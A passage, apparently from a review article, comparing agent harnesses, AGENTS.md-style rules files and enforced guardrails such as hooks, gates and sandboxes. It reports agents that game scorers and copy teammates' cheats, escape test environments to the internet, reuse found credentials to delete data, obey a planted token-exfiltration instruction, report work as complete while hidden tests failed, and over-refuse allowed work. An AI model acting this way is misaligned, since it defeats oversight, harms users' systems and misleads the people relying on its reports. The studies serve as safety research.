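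A successful patch doesn't prove that the diagnosis behind it was correct either. Without the diagnosis stage, HarnessFix lost more than half of its gain on every benchmark, so the stage does seem to help. Yet Meta-Harness, a rival system that searches for better harness code without this kind of diagnosis, scored only 2.6 to 5.0 points lower than the full HarnessFix, though it used roughly 64 to 101 percent more tokens.

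Moving the repaired GAIA harness to other models was a more informative test. Chen and colleagues had developed it with GPT-5 mini, and ran four other models in it without adapting it to them. Those models gained 5.5 to 9.5 points, compared with 14.5 to 17.7 when HarnessFix repaired the harness for each model separately. About a third to three fifths of the gain carried over, depending on the model, and this part seems to come from fixing faults in the harness itself. The flaws found on GAIA fit that explanation, since they included missing API configuration and unsupported document formats, which would hinder any model. The rest of the gain seems to come from fitting the harness to a particular model's behavior.

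### LangChain's 13.7 points

The best-known result of this kind comes from LangChain, which sells tools for building agents. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* reports that the company raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8 to 66.5 percent while using the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex.

LangChain had other agents read the failed runs and look for patterns. Most often, the agent had written a solution, reread its own code, decided that it looked fine and stopped without testing it. The company made several changes in response:

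- The system prompt told the agent to plan, build, test and then fix.
- A hook caught the agent as it tried to finish and reminded it to check its work against the task.
- Another hook mapped the directories and looked for installed tools at the start.
- The harness warned the agent when time was running short.
- After repeated edits to the same file, the harness suggested that the agent reconsider its approach.

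The result supports the claim that a harness can make a large difference to a fixed model's performance. But LangChain tuned the harness on the same 89 tasks it used for the final score, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other work. LangChain also introduced the changes together and didn't report what each one contributed.

The amount of reasoning varied as well. The final version used the highest reasoning setting for planning and checking and a lower one in between. In other runs, the highest setting throughout scored only 53.9 percent because the agent ran out of time, while the next setting down scored 63.6 percent. LangChain doesn't say which setting produced the original 52.8 percent. It is debatable whether the setting counts as part of the model or the harness, since the harness chooses it but it changes how the model works.

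Untested code is also hard to blame on the harness, because the model could have run the tests but stopped without doing so. LangChain describes the loop detector as a workaround for current models' weaknesses and expects such aids to become unnecessary as models improve.

These changes worked mainly by giving the agent information and reminders, rather than by blocking actions. The 13.7 points are therefore evidence for better support in the harness, but they don't show that preventing dangerous tool calls would have a similar effect.

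### Do better models make the harness matter less?

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model affects success most and that the harness matters less with each generation of models. Changing the model moved the success rate by as much as 51.5 percentage points within SWE-agent and 31.5 within OpenHands. They report that the gap between harnesses running the same model fell from 19.4 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5.

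The decline is less steep if we include every harness in their dataset that ran the same model on its own.

| Model | Lowest result | Highest result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent, 33.6% | OpenHands, 53.0% | 19.4 points |
| Kimi K2 | CodeSweep, 53.4% | OpenHands, 65.4% | 12.0 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent, 66.6% | EPAM-AI, 76.8% | 10.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands, 78.3% | Sonar, 79.2% | 0.9 points |

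The 3.8-point figure leaves out EPAM-AI, which did better than the other two harnesses with Claude 4 Sonnet. The 0.9-point figure compares OpenHands with Sonar, because the dataset has no run of Claude Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent. The gap still narrows, but the trend is based on a few comparisons between different pairs of harnesses, with one run per task. There was also less room for a large gap among the highest scores, because all 19 agents failed the same 55 of the 500 tasks.

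Whether the agents solved the same tasks is better evidence. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two harnesses had the same outcome on 71 percent of tasks, and with Claude Opus 4.5, on 93 percent. Two agents that solve most tasks will often agree by chance, but agreement corrected for chance still rose, from a kappa of about 0.43 to about 0.79. With a strong model, then, the choice between these harnesses made little difference even to which bugs the agent fixed.

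Agents that shared a harness but not a model agreed on as few as 47 percent of tasks. This low figure largely reflects which models were compared, so it is weaker evidence for the model's importance than it seems. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1 percent of tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6 percent, so those two could have agreed on at most 48.5 percent.

Some failures seem to be ones that an ordinary harness could not prevent. Twelve of the tasks that no agent solved needed a change of ten lines or fewer in a single file. The best agent found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten. In one task, a bug doubled a figure's resolution each time a program saved and reloaded it. The agent tried to fix this in four files of display code, but the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the twelve failures to this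 kind of misjudgement about where a fix belongs. A permission check or a sandbox would not have prevented these mistakes.

These results can be reconciled with Chen and colleagues' because the two studies made different comparisons. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared general-purpose harnesses that competing teams had already developed for the same benchmark. Similarly, Trivedy and Yurtsev report in *Evaluating DeepAgents CLI on Terminal Bench 2.0* that an earlier version of LangChain's agent scored about 42.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they describe as on par with Claude Code. Chen and colleagues compared a harness with a version repaired for the failures it had just produced. The gains from these repairs didn't shrink consistently with stronger models. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 12.7 points and the weaker GPT-5 mini gained 8.9. A team may therefore gain little by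 switching from one mature harness to another but can still gain a lot by fixing the flaws it finds in its own runs.

All these studies measure whether the agent finished the task, not how much harm it did. The harness may matter as much for preventing harm with a strong model as with a weak one. In the PocketOS case, an agent used a token it had found to delete the company's database. A more careful model might never have looked for the token, but the token's permissions determined how much any agent could delete with it.

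### Cheating rates across models

Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a build cache shared by several teams deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team still needed.

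The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat much less than their competitors", 2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
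| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

We can attribute these differences to the models only if we know that all of them ran in the same harness, and the tracker's overview doesn't say so. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), an earlier cheating benchmark, used one simple harness for many models. Even so, differences in harness are unlikely to explain all the variation in Gray Swan's table. If each developer's models ran in that developer's own harness, Google's models would probably have shared one, yet their rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent.

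How often a model cheats depends partly on the task and the environment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering a function used for grading. Some models almost never took the shortcuts, but they did so more often on harder versions of the tasks. Simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7 percent, without reducing task success. Those figures imply a drop from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent.

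The information a harness shows the model can also raise the rate of cheating just as much. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent still did so when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat.

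The experiments show that the contents of the shared record affected whether the model chose to cheat. Someone who read only one of those trajectories would see the model cheat and would probably blame it. A harness that removed rejected cheats from the record might prevent some of the copying, although Vaid's abstract doesn't report testing this.

### A case with faults on both sides

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be secure. Anthropic examined its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models were working on cybersecurity tests. They had been told in their instructions that everything around them was simulated, and they believed it, but a misconfiguration had connected them to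 the internet.

Under the seven-layer scheme, this is a flaw in the execution environment, and partly a flaw in context because the instructions were also wrong. But the models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt to conceal it.

Anthropic's judgement is reasonable, but the false instructions make it hard to say how much of the behaviour came from the model. The cleanest test would be to give the same models the same evidence with accurate instructions, and then give other models the original, inaccurate instructions. The answer matters less for prevention, because a working network block would have kept even a reckless model off the internet, and a team can test the block before a run starts. It is much harder to verify in advance how a model will weigh evidence that contradicts its instructions.

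## Do written rules prevent failures?

Written rules have the same problem as those inaccurate instructions, because their effect depends on how a model weighs them against the rest of its prompt. They are still popular and easy to write. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with a context file, the paper's term for files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md.

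Most of the rules developers put in these files have little to do with preventing failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 25,532 rules from 679 files on GitHub for *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. About 65 percent were project-specific, such as where to find an API key. Only 3 percent were safety rules, such as a ban on modifying unrelated files.

### How a rule reaches the model

The harness copies the rules file into the prompt, so the model receives it as an instruction. The model sees the project's code later, as tool output. Xu and Wu (2026) argue in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that this difference matters because developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions.

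Xu and Wu built 40 Python projects in which the rules file and the existing code disagreed, for example over whether to use print statements or logging. Claude Code and Codex CLI added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated rules file in 90.1 percent of their choices, even when they had noticed the disagreement. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, and the test pass rate rose from 89.4 to 100 percent.

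Models can follow rules too faithfully, and an old rule can do damage. Rules also tend to stay in the file after the failures that prompted them have stopped. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* takes its title from this pattern.

At other times the model misses the rule, perhaps because it never loaded it. Dhuri cites a study in which agents, without a reminder, opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs. (That count excludes AGENTS.md, which the harness loads automatically.) The model may also become less likely to follow a rule it has loaded as the session goes on. In another experiment that Dhuri cites, with 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the odds of compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions, although this result was exploratory.

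The model may also misapply a rule. For example, "Never commit secrets" works only if the model recognises a secret. The user's request, other rules and any other text the agent reads can also override a rule, and the developers' complaints about broken instructions, described earlier, suggest that this happens often.

The person who wrote the rule gets no warning of any of this. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because neither the file nor the agent shows whether anything will enforce its rules. Yan compared 870 security rules from public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls and found that between 4 and 16 percent had a control that could enforce them, depending on how exactly the control had to fit. For example, a developer can block the command `rails credentials` with a permission setting, but no built-in control checks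 commits for secrets. The study left out hooks, and a team can enforce some of the remaining rules by writing its own executable checks.

### How AgentGuard turns failures into rules

Developers usually write rules from experience or copy them from other projects. Dai and Wang tried to derive them from recorded failures instead. Their system, AgentGuard, learned from traces that *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) had collected by provoking agents into misbehaving.

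ABTest started from 400 GitHub issues about Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The researchers extracted 47 workflow patterns and 128 kinds of action from them, and a language model combined these into 647 test cases. All the cases used one repository, Click, a fairly small Python library. In one case, the agent had to delete a test report it had just generated. It deleted the file but then reran the tests, which recreated it. The agent also tried to edit an unrelated test.

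Running the cases with five combinations of agent and model produced 1,573 suspected anomalies. Reviewers confirmed 642 and classed 134 of those as critical and 368 as minor. The models were all small or old, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

Dai and Wang used 461 of the 642 traces to write rules. For each trace, AgentGuard records the abnormal action, its context, its outcome, the supporting evidence and the stage of work when it happened. It then converts this record into a rule with five fields. The table shows the rule for the test-editing case described earlier.

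| Field | What it specifies | In the test-editing case |
|---|---|---|
| When | The situation in which the rule applies | The task calls for a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug |
| DoNot | The action to avoid | Changing the assertion to get past the failure |
| Unless | Conditions that permit the action | The task explicitly asks for a corrected test |
| Instead | The smallest safe alternative that still serves the task | Fix the code and run the test again |
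| ApplyAt | The stage of work | Modifying the project and validating the change |

Without the Unless field, this rule would ban all edits to tests, even when a test is wrong.

AgentGuard next removes repository names and file paths unless this would change when a rule applies. It merges duplicates, and it absorbs a specific rule into a general one only if the general rule wouldn't forbid any additional legitimate work. If two rules prescribe different responses to what looks like the same action, it keeps them separate or narrows their conditions. This process reduced the 461 findings to 15 rules.

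Loading all 15 rules every time would lengthen the prompt, so AgentGuard sorts them into five groups, such as command execution and project changes. The main instruction is for the model to identify the type of work and load the relevant rules before it uses a tool. This step also depends on the model following written instructions, so a rule may fail to load if the model misjudges the work.

None of this blocks anything: if the model ignores the rule, the harness will still carry out the edit.

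### The 600-run trial

Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 tasks that had not been used to write them. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with AgentGuard and three times without it. Every task combined legitimate steps with one "adversarial" step, which could be an unsafe request, a missing file or command, or an ambiguous instruction. To succeed fully, the agent had to avoid any abnormal action, handle the adversarial step correctly and finish all the legitimate work that was still safe and possible.

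| Outcome | Without AgentGuard (300 runs) | With AgentGuard (300 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Adversarial step handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The fall in abnormal runs is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 33 to 52 percentage points. It is also fairly consistent across tasks. The agent behaved abnormally only without the rules in 41 tasks, only with them in 3, and under both conditions in 33.

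Full success rose much less, partly because of over-refusal, in which the agent refuses or abandons work that was allowed, safe and possible. For example, an agent might rightly decline an unsafe step but then drop the rest of the task. The 7-point fall in completed legitimate work could be due to chance, but the rise in over-refusal could not. Reviewers credited the rules with preventing an abnormal action in 129 runs, and in 100 of those the agent lost no legitimate work, so the rules did more than make the agent refuse everything. The rules added about 2.5 percent to the cost of a run.

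The trial's main weakness is that every task contained a trap and had already been failed by at least one agent. We can therefore infer very little about ordinary work from the 69 percent baseline. If most tasks contain no trap, the rules have fewer failures to prevent, but the agent may still refuse things it should do. The trial didn't include any trap-free tasks to measure this.

The held-out tasks were also similar to the tasks whose traces led to the rules. Both sets used the same repository, and ABTest built them from the same patterns and actions. The rules might help less on a different project, or with a stronger model that makes different mistakes.

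The three reviewers could see which runs had the rules, because the instructions appeared in the traces. Their close agreement before discussion (a kappa of 0.87) doesn't rule out a shared bias. They also had to judge what counted as "abnormal", a category that covers much more than serious harm.

Finally, the trial compared adding AgentGuard with adding no text, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the 15 rules and how much would have come from any instructions to be careful.

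### Do the contents of a rule matter?

Zhang and colleagues did include other kinds of text, and their results suggest that last gap is important. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, changing only the rules file. They chose tasks that the agent had solved in one or two of three earlier attempts.

| Rules file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
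| Rules written by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Rules drawn at random from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Popular rules | 60.3% |
| Rules for a different field of programming | 58.6% |
| Rules for the right field | 56.9% |
| Popular rules with the sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| CLAUDE.md files without format conversion | 56.9% |

Random rules did as well as carefully chosen ones, and rules for the wrong field did slightly better than rules for the right one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any structured set of instructions makes the model more careful.

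A simpler explanation is that the baseline was unlucky. No single comparison in the table is statistically significant. The researchers rely on all seven files beating the baseline, which would be unlikely to happen by chance if the comparisons were independent. But all seven files are compared with the same 58 runs without rules, so one bad set of runs would make every file look good. In a second experiment on the same tasks, the agent solved 60.3 percent without rules, averaged over three sets of runs. Only two of the seven files beat that figure, by 3.5 points. In a later experiment on 35 tasks, the agent solved 65.7 percent with 18 curated rules and between 68.6 and 74.3 percent with none. It isn't clear from these data that the rules helped at all.

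The paper's title comes from a test of those 18 rules. The researchers removed one at a time and checked whether the agent solved more or fewer of the 35 tasks. Removing any of three prohibitions, against refactoring unrelated code, installing new dependencies, or modifying unrelated files, reduced the success rate by more than 5 points. The rate rose by more than 5 points when they removed any of four positive instructions, which told the agent to read the test files, follow the code style, handle edge cases, and preserve backward compatibility. Removing any of the other eleven made little difference.

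A prohibition may well be less distracting, since it matters only when the agent is about to do the forbidden thing, whereas "handle edge cases" gives it extra work on every task. But the evidence is thin. The only individually significant result was for the ban on unrelated refactoring. Removing that rule lowered performance by 20 points, but the result would not be significant after correcting for the testing of 18 rules. The 5-point threshold amounts to two tasks out of 35, and the pattern disappears if the threshold is 10 points. When the researchers instead applied each rule by itself to 17 tasks that the agent normally solved, the ban on new dependencies was among the worst rules, with 4 failures.

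The benchmark also favours small patches, so a rule against unrelated changes has an advantage it might not have in, say, a large redesign. The "guardrails" in the title are written prohibitions, so the study contains no evidence about checks that block an action.

### Agents follow context files without solving more tasks

Gloaguen and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether these files help agents complete tasks. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new ones from 12 less familiar Python repositories whose developers had written context files. Four pairs of agent and model attempted the tasks without a context file and with one the agent had generated. The pairs also attempted the new tasks with the developers' file.

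Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised the cost by 20 to 23 percent, and developers' files raised it by up to 19 percent.

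The agents did follow the instructions. They used `uv`, a Python package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the project, which explains the extra cost. But overviews of the codebase, which are commonly recommended, didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner. GPT-5.1 mini spent steps looking for the context file and rereading it, although the text was already in its prompt.

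The way the harness supplies AGENTS.md may have little effect on correctness. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared loading the full file every time with letting the agent retrieve selected pages. According to Dhuri's summary, there was no measurable difference in correctness.

Test results capture only part of a rules file's effect, though. If a file forbids a library and the agent obeys, the developer gets what they wanted, but the test score stays the same. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore recommend reserving these files for requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the repository, such as unusual conventions.

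### Two rules that clashed

A rules file can also make an agent fail. Dhuri tested a single 278-word file with Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model). Claude Code worked on twenty small web applications and the others mostly on twelve, with three tasks in each application. Dhuri scored the results with hidden tests written before any run. Each agent worked with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule, a control that the AgentGuard trial lacked.

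Dhuri registered nine predictions and the analysis code the day before the runs began. Almost none of them got a clear answer.

| Prediction about the rules file | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Fewer bugs than with no file | Inconclusive: no real bugs of the kinds checked in any condition |
| Fewer bugs than with the neutral file | Not evaluated, because it depended on the first prediction |
| More new bugs by the third task, as the rules fade | Inconclusive |
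| Hidden-test score no more than 5 points lower than with no file | Inconclusive: 7.7 points lower |
| Extra cost, due to the file's presence and not its rules | Supported in part, for Claude Code only |
| Fewer violations at each of four security boundaries (four predictions) | No verdict: too few runs |

Nearly all of the 7.7-point drop came from Codex CLI, which passed 99.0 percent of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7 percent with it. The other three agents changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI passed every test with the neutral file, so prompt length didn't cause the drop.

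The cause was a conflict between two rules. One required any operation that might be retried to be idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. For example, a customer whose payment request is sent twice should pay only once. To achieve this, the operation had to require a unique key from the caller. The other rule required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified.

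Codex CLI required a key for operations where the task hadn't mentioned one, so the application rejected the hidden tests' requests, which had no key. The other agents gave priority to the task. Codex CLI's reading was defensible, because another rule in the file was to resolve ambiguity by choosing the strictest reading consistent with the task. Dhuri, who wrote the file, the tasks and the tests, hadn't noticed the conflict.

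In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported the work complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. In one of those steps, it reported that all 17 tests had passed, but only 1 of 3 hidden tests did. Its report was true of its own tests, and it mentioned the new key requirement. But it had written those tests to match its misunderstanding, so they couldn't reveal the mistake.

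The 11 steps come from only four applications, because each later task inherited the error from the first. The applications were also small, with 5 to 12 hidden tests each, so one misreading could make half of an application's tests fail. The size of the drop therefore means little outside this experiment. The finding that does apply elsewhere is that one of four agents interpreted the same file differently from the others, and the author learned this only from tests the agents couldn't see.

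Zhang and colleagues looked for interactions between rules more systematically, by testing five pairs separately and together. In one pair, the apparent interaction was well within ordinary variation. The agent solved 24 of 35 tasks with neither rule, 25 and 26 with each rule alone, and 23 with both. Stronger evidence of an interaction came from a rule that led the agent to solve six fewer tasks when used alone, but no fewer when combined with a second rule.

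The one-sentence fix that Xu and Wu found suggests that stating which instructions take precedence in a conflict could partly solve the problem. A line putting the task ahead of the general rules might have prevented Codex CLI's loss, though nobody has tested that.

### A rules file and a gate at the same boundary

The second half of Dhuri's experiment comes closest to comparing a written rule with an enforced guardrail. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode faced four temptations, each in five repositories:

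- a service that refused a request, next to an old route marked "do not use"
- an expired credential, next to a more powerful token and a destructive administrative command
- a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address
- a recommendation to install an invented software package

The rules file had one extra rule for each temptation. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

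For the first three, Dhuri also built a gate, an ordinary program between the agent and a mock service that blocked a fixed list of requests. Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without the rules file, first with no gate and then with it. Comparing the runs without the gate would have shown how often agents crossed a boundary when only a written rule prohibited it, which is the most important comparison here. But the script put the gate in front of every run, so that comparison couldn't be made. Dhuri discovered the error more than two weeks later.

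The gate's log shows that agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. That difference is too small to show whether the file had any effect. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests, but they came from only five runs, all by OpenCode, and the gate's author knew every forbidden request in advance.

The runs with the neutral file had no gate. In 7 of these 45 runs, the agent's forbidden request reached the mock service, which rejected it in 3. In 2 of the other 4, the agent sent its token to the planted address.

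One result does suggest that a written rule restrained an agent. OpenCode used the powerful token it had found in all 5 runs without a file and in 4 of 5 with the neutral file. With the rules file, which prohibited agents from using any credential they hadn't received for the task, the token never reached the service. Five runs per condition is a very small sample, but the result with the neutral file makes it hard to attribute the change to extra text.

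The exception was a run with the rules file in which OpenCode took an administrator's token from a backup file and tried it on the destructive command. The gate denied seven requests in that run. The agent made these attempts even though AGENTS.md required a second person to confirm such a call. In its final message, it cited this rule and said it had no confirmation.

### Why the results differ

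The studies measured different things, so they disagree less than their main findings suggest. Rules clearly change what agents do. AgentGuard's rules reduced abnormal actions, and the agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested used the tools mentioned in their context files. But with AgentGuard, the agent completed slightly less of its legitimate work, and Gloaguen and colleagues found a similar result for context files. The agent's rate of full success rose with AgentGuard because it handled the traps better, and most benchmarks don't have traps.

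How much the rules could help also depended on the choice of tasks. Dai and Wang used tasks with a record of failure, and more than two thirds of their baseline runs failed. Dhuri's agents passed 98.2 percent of the hidden tests without any rules and wrote no bugs of the kinds the file addressed, so the file could do little to improve their results but could still make them worse.

Selection can also explain the gap between the two SWE-bench studies. Zhang and colleagues reported a gain of up to 13.8 percentage points, or eight extra tasks, but on 58 tasks they chose because the outcome was uncertain. If the rules made no difference to the other 442 tasks in the benchmark, the gain over all 500 would be 1.6 points, which Gloaguen and colleagues could easily have missed.

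The model probably matters too, but how is less clear. The largest benefit came with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a weaker model may benefit more from a reminder not to invent a missing file. But Dhuri's rules did the most damage to Codex CLI, which ran the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol. A model that follows instructions more closely may be hurt more by bad ones. These studies used different rules and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the model's effect. A better test would give AgentGuard's 15 rules and a neutral text of the same length to a weak and a strong model, on tasks with and without traps. Reviewers would score the runs without knowing which text the agent had read.

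## What do enforced guardrails stop, and at what cost?

An enforced guardrail works even if the model doesn't follow instructions, but it can stop only the actions it detects. Different kinds of guardrail check different things, so they tend to miss different failures.

| Guardrail | What it examines | What it can do | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The proposed command, as a person reads it | Approve or reject | Danger that a hurried person doesn't notice |
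| Deterministic hook | The tool call's name and arguments, and sometimes the state of the files | Allow, ask or deny by fixed rules | Effects that the text of the call doesn't reveal |
| Model classifier | The tool call and part of the conversation | Allow or block by judgement | Actions that resemble something the user approved |
| Sandbox or limited credential | Each attempt to reach a file, address or service | Permit or refuse access | Harm done with access that the task requires |
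| Gate at test or commit | The finished change | Accept or reject | Anything that took effect earlier |

### A rule for deleting files

Agents often delete files in ordinary work, so a team can't simply ban deletion. The hook below lets an agent clean up inside the project folder and prompts the developer about anything that would be hard to restore.

```
before the agent deletes files:
    if the hook cannot work out the full list of files:
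        ASK
    for each file on the list:
        location = the file's real location, after following links
        if location is outside the project folder:
            DENY "outside the project"
        if location is inside the folder that stores the Git history:
            DENY "project history"
    if every file is either new in this session or saved unchanged in Git:
        ALLOW
    otherwise:
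        ASK

if the hook itself crashes:
    DENY
```

The hook allows the agent to delete a test report it has just generated. If the agent tries to delete the developer's uncommitted notes, the hook prompts the developer to approve or reject the deletion. If the agent tries to delete a folder in another project, the hook blocks the deletion and returns the reason, and the model can try something else.

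The hook's link-following step matters in cases like the reported Windows deletion. But if a script deletes the files, the hook receives only a request to run the script, with no list of files to check. The team could have the hook require approval for every script, which would interrupt a lot of harmless work, or rely on a sandbox for that case.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (for instance, the agent is about to run Python code), a condition (the code contains a destructive command) and a response. The response can stop the run, ask the user, carry out a preset action or make the model reconsider.

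In one paper, researchers tested hand-written rules on 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent produced code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those cases, or 79 percent. In two categories, the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw, so there was nothing to catch. Excluding those categories raises the figure to 91 percent, which matches the paper's claim of more than 90 percent.

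The researchers inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless. About one flag in six was therefore a needless interruption, even though every instruction in the test was risky. The test included no ordinary coding tasks, so it can't show how often the rules would interrupt normal work. The researchers had also written the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks.

Because writing rules by hand is slow, OpenAI's o1 was also used to write them from a tenth of the examples. Those rules caught 87 percent of the remaining risky code. Some failed because o1 had listed only the sensitive files in its examples, so the rules missed similar ones. In a parallel test with a simulated household robot, o1 wrote a rule that was too broad. Told to prevent unsafe pouring, it banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

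*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, which gives each agent a signed list of capabilities and limits, such as the web domains it may contact. Before each tool call, an authorisation service checks that the passport is active and lists the required capability, that a policy exists for that capability, and that no rule in the policy forbids the call's arguments. The service denies the call if any check fails, and the harness denies the call if it can't reach the service. The specification includes an option to ask a person, but the reference implementation doesn't support it yet.

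In a public contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers talked the model into a forbidden action 74.6 percent of the time under a permissive policy. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. One would expect this from a program that doesn't read the attackers' arguments. Dhuri's gate worked for the same reason, blocking every forbidden request in the five runs where agents made one. But a policy that refused everything would also have stopped every attack, so the contest result doesn't show how much legitimate work got through. Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, also has an interest in the system.

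Uchibeke explicitly leaves out permitted actions with unintended side effects. That is a large omission for coding agents, because many of the failures in developers' logs and bug reports came from commands the agent was allowed to run. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a similar design, adds that the passport identifies the agent but not the person behind each message.

### Which policies can be enforced at all?

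Some policies are beyond any hook, however well someone writes it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's actions and halt the program before it breaks a policy. He proved in 2000 that such monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. If $P$ is the set of all runs that obey the policy, then $P$ is a safety property when

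$$\forall x \notin P \;\; \exists n \;\; \forall y: \;\; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P$$

Here $x$ is a run that breaks the policy, $x_{\le n}$ is its first $n$ actions, and $y$ is any way the run could continue from there. In words, every violation shows up in some finite opening part of the run, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. The sequence of actions must also be enough to tell whether a run complies (Basin et al., 2012).

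The rule "Do not delete outside this folder" meets both conditions. If the agent's twelfth action deletes a file somewhere else, the agent has already broken the rule, even if it later restores the file. A monitor can check whether the file is in the folder and, if it isn't, stop the deletion before it runs.

The requirement "implement what the user meant" meets neither condition. An agent that hasn't built the right feature yet might still build it, so the run never reaches a point where it has definitely failed. Halting it would only guarantee that the feature stays unfinished. The agent's sequence of actions also doesn't specify what the user meant. A deadline would set a point of failure, but the monitor still couldn't build the feature, and someone would still have to judge whether the result matched what the user meant.

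*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to agents. Its gate decides whether to allow each action before the action takes effect, rather than halting the whole run, and it cannot undo what it has allowed. Assuming the gate always gets correct answers to the factual questions in its policy, it can enforce the policy without blocking any compliant action if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can track it with the memory it has. Spending caps meet both conditions, as does a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

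Because actions are irreversible, a gate can't enforce some policies that a more flexible monitor could. One of Ray's examples is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor can enforce this if it can hold a payment back until the confirmation arrives, but a gate has to decide on the payment immediately. For the same reason, a gate can require that tests pass before a deployment, but it can't make sure that someone checks the deployment afterwards.

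Ray also proves that no program can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and rules can test whether they are zero. A program can always tell for suitably restricted rules whose counters only go up, and these are enough for caps and quotas. This is a good reason to keep the rule language simple, since a rule that can never block anything looks the same as one that works.

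### What people approve

A permission prompt leaves the difficult judgement to a person, who may well know what the user meant. But people approve almost every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93 percent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 percent. Most commands are safe, so approving nearly all of them isn't necessarily careless. However, the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they read plans more closely, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

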